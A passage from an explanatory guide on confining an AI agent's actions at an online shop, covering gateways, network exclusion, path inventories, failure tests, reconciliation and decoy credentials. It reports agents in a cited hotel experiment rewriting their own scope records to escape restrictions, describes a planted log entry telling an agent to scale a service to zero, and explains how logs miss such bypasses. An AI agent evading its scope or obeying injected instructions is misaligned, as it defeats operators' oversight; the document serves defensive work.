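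Millstone and colleagues work for Redpanda Data and based the prototype on the company's production system. A fault in the simulated systems affected 116 trials in the primary comparison, but excluding them changed the main estimate only slightly, to 40.5 points. More importantly for the shop, the results apply only if all the agent's traffic passes through the proxy, so a deployment has to exclude every other route.

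### A reference architecture for Kubernetes

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes how to combine exclusion and routing on Kubernetes. The design is for agents that maintain clusters, for example by reading logs and restarting failed services. It assumes that an attacker can control every tool call the agent makes.

The pods that run the agent can reach only a name server, a gateway and the service that hosts the language model. They have no route to the Kubernetes API server, which carries out changes to the cluster, so the agent has to request changes through the gateway. The gateway passes allowed requests to separate tool servers that hold the necessary credentials. Code written by the agent runs in sandboxes with no outgoing network access.

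The gateway checks the details of a request as well as the tool's name. Suppose an attacker plants a log entry telling the agent to reduce the checkout service to zero running copies. The agent is normally allowed to change the number of copies, but the gateway rejects a request to set it to zero. If someone has misconfigured the gateway, a rule in the API server rejects the same change. That rule applies to any request made under an agent's identity, so it would still work if the agent found a token and a direct route to the API server.

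The large cloud providers differ in their support for domain rules, according to Podala Narasimha. Microsoft offers them as a paid add-on, which may slow down above roughly 1,000 requests per second per pod. Google's version handles at most 50 addresses for each domain name. Amazon's own network plugin doesn't support them, so its customers need Cilium or a mandatory proxy.

The architecture is untested. Podala Narasimha evaluated it by matching threats to controls and reasoning through four hypothetical attacks. The paper reports no measured attack rates or delays and no results from a red team (a group that tries to break a system's defences), and it leaves its proposed experiments for future work.

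The sample network policy also leaves the DNS channel open because it lets agent pods look up any name. A team that adopts the policy should restrict lookups to the names the agent needs.

The model service is harder to restrict because the agent can't work without it. Anything the agent reads may go to the model's provider, as Podala Narasimha acknowledges. The sample policy allows traffic to a public address shared by many customers of Amazon's model service, so it allows requests made through an attacker's account as well as the company's. A private connection to the service keeps this traffic off the public internet, but the operator still has to restrict which accounts the agent can use through it.

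## Finding the paths that remain

The shop has now removed credentials, restricted its database roles and closed network routes, but any of these repairs may have missed a path. The team can search for gaps more safely by starting from an effect the shop wants to prevent, such as a $950 refund without approval, and working out what could cause it. Going through the agent's list of tools would miss a login in a forgotten configuration file, because that login isn't a tool. Another reason to start from the effect, given in *Metis* (2026), a design for controlling agents' tool calls, is that tools with different checks can produce the same effect, so a claim about a gate has to state which paths to the effect it covers.

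### An inventory for one effect

For each protected effect, the team lists:

1. every system that can cause it, including programs that later act on data the agent has changed
2. every credential or other proof that each system accepts
3. every route from the agent's environment to each system, including routes through other programs.

These are the far ends, acceptance rules and routes that determine whether an effect is possible. The table lists them for the unapproved $950 refund. In this example, the intermediary is in place, and the shop has also kept the restricted database role for agents in case somebody later reopens a route to the database.

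| System | What it accepts | Route from the agent | Test and expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund API | A request from the intermediary | Through the intermediary | Request $950 without approval: the API holds the request |
| Database | The application's, migrator's or an administrator's login | None | Connect from the agent's environment: no connection. Insert a refund under the agent role, from a machine that has a route: permission error |
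| Payout job | Any approved row in the refunds table | Only through the database | The database tests cover it |
| Payment provider | The payment key | None, except charge lookups through the intermediary | Connect directly: no connection. Request a refund through the lookup operation: refusal |
| Approval system | A supervisor's login | None | Approve a refund with each credential the agent holds: refusal |
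| Hosting provider's management API | A cloud credential, including one from the metadata service | None | Connect to the API and to the metadata service: no connection |
| Release process | A code change that a reviewer has approved | The code repository, if the agent also edits the shop's code | Submit a harmless change without review: no release |

The last three systems don't pay refunds, so a team could easily leave them out. But a false approval would make the refund API accept the $950 request, and anyone who controls the hosting account or the release process could install a refund service without a limit.

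The database can help fill in the second column. This PostgreSQL query lists the roles that may add or change refunds:

```sql
SELECT rolname
FROM pg_roles
WHERE has_any_column_privilege(rolname, 'shop.refunds', 'INSERT, UPDATE')
ORDER BY rolname;
```

The result should include the application, payout and refund_writer roles, the table's owner, administrators, and PostgreSQL's built-in role for writing all data. The agent role should not appear. The query doesn't show functions that write with their owner's permissions, or roles that a login can switch to without inheriting their permissions, so these need separate checks.

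For the third column, *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) gives a useful list of 15 paths by which an agent's actions can take effect. By its analysis, a gateway for web-based tool servers, with no other restrictions, reliably checks only one of them. The gateway misses paths such as a background program that keeps running after the tool call that started it, a local helper program that forwards requests, and a task that the agent submits to a scheduler. The scheduler deserves particular attention at the shop because, if it is outside the agent's container, it may run the task where the container's network rules don't apply. A background program inside the container is still subject to those rules.

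The list, which Toyoda and colleagues compiled in discussion with two AI models, may not be complete. Their test workload exercises only four of the 15 paths, and their conclusions about the other 11 come from analysing the designs.

### Tests that should fail

The team then attempts each forbidden connection and operation from inside the agent's environment, using the agent's user account, container and credentials. A test from a developer's laptop shows only what the laptop can reach. A script should make the attempts, because a model might refuse to try some connections and leave them untested.

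A failed attempt is evidence that a path is closed only if the same attempt would succeed where it is allowed. If the database address in the script is misspelled, the connection fails even when the path is open, and the test appears to pass. The shop can rule this out by running the same script from the refund service's machine, where the connection should work.

Baig and colleagues used such a positive control in their hotel system. A user with no hotels received no rows, while a user with different hotels received only the rows for those hotels, which showed that the server did return rows to a user entitled to them. Their login tests lacked this control. The server refused seven kinds of missing or altered credentials, but the researchers never presented a valid one, and they acknowledge that these tests show only that the server can refuse a login. They also found that an earlier version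 of one of their checks could not fail, because it printed the same verdict whatever the query returned.

If the network blocks the agent from the database, an attempt to insert a refund fails before the database checks any permissions, so the failure doesn't test them. The shop therefore needs to test the agent role from a machine that can connect to the database, as in the table. It should also try each forbidden destination by name and by IP address, over both IPv4 and IPv6, because a firewall rule for one version may not cover the other.

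These tests can do damage if a control is missing. A test that manages to write to the refunds table would lead to a real payment within the hour. The shop should run these tests on a copy of the system that has the same roles and network rules as production but is connected to the payment provider's test mode. Connection tests can run in production, since they don't need to request a refund.

*ZeroGate* also recommends stopping the gate to test whether any other program can still carry out the protected operation. With the shop's intermediary switched off, the agent should not be able to get any refund, even for $80. If a refund goes through, it took another path. A gate that only records what it would have refused can help a team find missing connections, but it can't show that anything would be prevented.

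Network tests don't cover everything an agent can affect. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), which examines how agent frameworks stop actions, describes a design in which the operating system forces all of a tool's network traffic through a gate. Files, shared memory and messages between local programs still need separate restrictions, so the shop should also test whether the agent can write to files that another program reads, such as those in a scheduled-tasks folder. The weakest design in the paper relies on developers to wrap every tool in checking code. If they forget one, that tool's actions take effect without an error.

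### Why a count of paths can mislead

The results of such tests are easily summarized as "all 123 paths are mediated". *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) made that claim about a gateway built into Anima OS, an experimental operating system, and later withdrew it. Agents on Anima OS run in a sandbox and request files, network access and other services through a fixed set of functions. The April 2026 version of the paper reported that all 123 paths from agents to the system passed through the gateway. The July revision enumerated the paths again and found 59, of which 43 passed through the gateway.

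Of the other 16, Son classifies five as read-only and five as reaching no resource that the gateway governs. The remaining six are system calls (direct requests from a program to the operating system) that reach such resources without passing through the gateway. Judging by their names, they store and fetch data, read and write stored values, and send and receive messages. Son plans to route them through the gateway, and for now claims complete mediation only for the sandbox's functions and the MCP tools.

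The original test could not have found these six calls. It generated its list of paths from the definition of the sandbox's interface, with about eight paths for each of the 15 functions, based on input types and possible errors, and confirmed that every listed path triggered the gateway. The April paper did state that its claim covered only this interface, but a test that takes its list from the guarded interface cannot find other ways into the system.

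The percentage also depends on which paths are counted. The gateway covers 73 percent of all 59 paths. Without the ten that Son considers read-only or irrelevant, it covers 43 of 49, or 88 percent. Counting only the sandbox's functions and the MCP tools, it covers 100 percent. The six uncovered calls exist in all three cases. Similarly, the shop's intermediary checks all three operations it offers, and would still do so if the agent also had the application's database login.

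Some measures called "coverage" measure something else. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines mediation coverage as the fraction of seven points in an agent's operation at which the controls can intervene. A control that can act only when an action is about to take effect scores one in seven, but it could stop every unapproved refund if all refunds passed that point. A system that scores seven out of seven could still miss a refund made with a forgotten login.

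A list of named paths is more useful than a coverage percentage, as long as it includes the paths that nobody has covered or tested. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) recommends treating uncovered channels as unknown. A lack of gateway records is not evidence that nothing happened unless all traffic has to go through the gateway.

### What a configuration check can see

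Some gaps can be found without running the agent. Kodathala's configuration scanner for aiAuthZ, for example, looks for built-in shell, file or web tools left enabled beside the gateway. It reports problems through an exit code, which an automated build can use to stop. Kodathala advises running the scanner in continuous integration, the automatic checks that follow each change to a project, instead of only at setup.

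Such a check is quick and catches a common mistake, but it covers only what the configuration declares. It wouldn't find a database password in an environment variable or an open route to the payment provider. An added tool called "order report" might accept any database query, which wouldn't be clear from its name. If somebody edited the file after an agent started, the agent may also still be using the old settings.

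A team can also inspect its tools' code. Baig and colleagues analysed their tool server's source code and found that every tool that used the database went through the module that adds the hotel filter. This is stronger evidence than a list of tool names, but it applies only to the version they analysed and doesn't cover a shell available alongside the tools.

### Matching refunds with decisions

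Reconciliation, the comparison of two records that should agree, can reveal a path that the team didn't think to test.

Suppose the shop's refunds table gained 1,240 rows last month. The shop compares each row with the refund API's log of approved decisions, matching on order and amount and using each decision only once. It finds a match for 1,237 rows, and someone must investigate the other three. One is a correction that an employee entered by hand during an outage. For another, the API approved the refund but crashed before saving the log entry. The last, a $40 refund, came from the agent's machine under the application's login.

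The shop's policy would have allowed that $40 refund, but the same path would have worked for a $950 one. If the shop runs the comparison before each hourly payout, it can also hold unmatched rows until someone checks them.

To catch refunds made directly with the payment key, the shop also has to compare the payment provider's statement with the refunds table. Neither comparison detects an agent that only reads data, since reading changes no rows. To detect reads, the shop would need the database's query log.

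The agent must not be able to write to the log of decisions. Otherwise it could add a refund and a matching approval, and the comparison would show no discrepancy. A deployment can allow this by accident if the refund API writes its log to the shop's database with the application's login, because anyone with that login can change both the refunds and the log. The log should be on a separate system, and only the refund API should have the credential for adding entries.

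The aiAuthZ gateway keeps its log on its own machine, and each entry includes a hash, a short value calculated from the entry and the previous hash. If someone edits or deletes an earlier entry, the later hashes no longer match. But a person with full control of the log could recalculate them all, so Kodathala recommends regularly copying the latest hash to an outside system that doesn't allow changes. A refund that never reached the gateway has no log entry, so the hashes can't reveal it.

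Toyoda and colleagues apply reconciliation to agents' actions in general. They compare a control's record of decisions with a record from the kernel, the part of the operating system that handles programs' requests for files and network connections. They then classify each action as checked, bypassed or prevented. An ordinary program can't easily avoid the kernel's record, but that record omits the content of requests and includes activity from unrelated programs. At the shop, it could show that the agent's machine connected to the payment provider, but not whether the agent looked up a charge or created a refund.

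### Bypasses that logs miss or misattribute

In the hotel experiment, the researchers' first detector found only five of the 12 agents that had changed the record of their own scope. It checked whether an agent had used a different session file from the one it was given, so it caught the five that had created new files and missed the seven that had edited the original. Baig and colleagues found all 12 by checking the server's log for the hotel in force on each call.

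An alarm for unfamiliar credentials would have the same weakness at the shop, because an agent might keep its own login and change the `support_tasks` table to link that login to another customer's task. The shop should therefore log both the login and the customer that the database used for each request, and compare that customer with the broker's original assignment.

Some hotel agents used the session file of a neighbouring trial, because the test setup kept all the files in one folder. The server recorded each call under the trial named in the file, so the log attributed the action to the wrong agent. In one case, a Claude agent that had leaked nothing appeared to have obeyed an injected instruction. The researchers found the error from the timestamps, because the calls in a real trial came within minutes of each other.

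Baig and colleagues argue that most production logs have this problem, because they identify a caller by the credential it presents. Investigators can avoid some false accusations if the log also records facts the caller can't easily choose, such as its network address. Per-task logins help too, because a request that arrives after its task has ended is suspicious.

The hotel system's log also doesn't record which filter a query applied, only which tables it used. If a user is allowed to see three hotels and the agent queries the wrong one of them, the log entry looks the same as it would for the right one.

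### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential, also called a honeytoken, is a password or key that no legitimate program uses. A team leaves it where an agent or intruder might find it and watches for attempts to use it. It should grant no access, so that it doesn't create another bypass path.

The shop could put a fake token for the intermediary in the agent's configuration file. If the agent used the token, the intermediary could refuse it and alert the security team. A database login for a role that PostgreSQL doesn't allow to log in would be less useful. PostgreSQL would refuse and record any attempt that reached it, but none would, because the agent's route to the database is closed.

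If each machine has a different decoy credential, an alert shows which machine the credential came from. The alert doesn't identify who used the credential, because someone may have copied it elsewhere, and a security scanner or a curious developer can also trigger an alert. A lack of alerts is weak evidence of safety, because the agent may not have looked for credentials or may have found a real one first.

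### When to test again

A test result applies to the tools, credentials and rules that were in place at the time. Certain changes call for particular tests:

- **Tools.** When the shop adds a tool or updates an MCP server, it should check which credentials the new version holds and what requests it accepts.
- **Tokens.** When somebody issues a token or widens its permissions, the shop should try the forbidden operations with that token at every service that might accept it.
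- **Network rules.** When a firewall rule, network policy or proxy setting changes, the shop should repeat the connection tests from every type of agent environment.

The shop should also run the tests on a schedule, because some changes happen without the agent's team knowing. A colleague might add a Kubernetes policy that allows all outgoing traffic, or a database administrator might grant a new permission to every role.

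Baig and colleagues' experience supports frequent checks. Their software relies on a handwritten description of each table, including whether the table marks deleted rows instead of removing them. Three descriptions were wrong, and one error caused a tool to return deleted records. The researchers found the errors when they began comparing the descriptions with the live database on every test run, which they recommend doing.

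Repeating old tests doesn't update the inventory. If the shop starts offering refunds as store credit through a new system, the existing tests will keep passing without contacting that system. Whoever adds it has to review the list of effects and add the system's credentials and routes to the inventory before an agent can use it.
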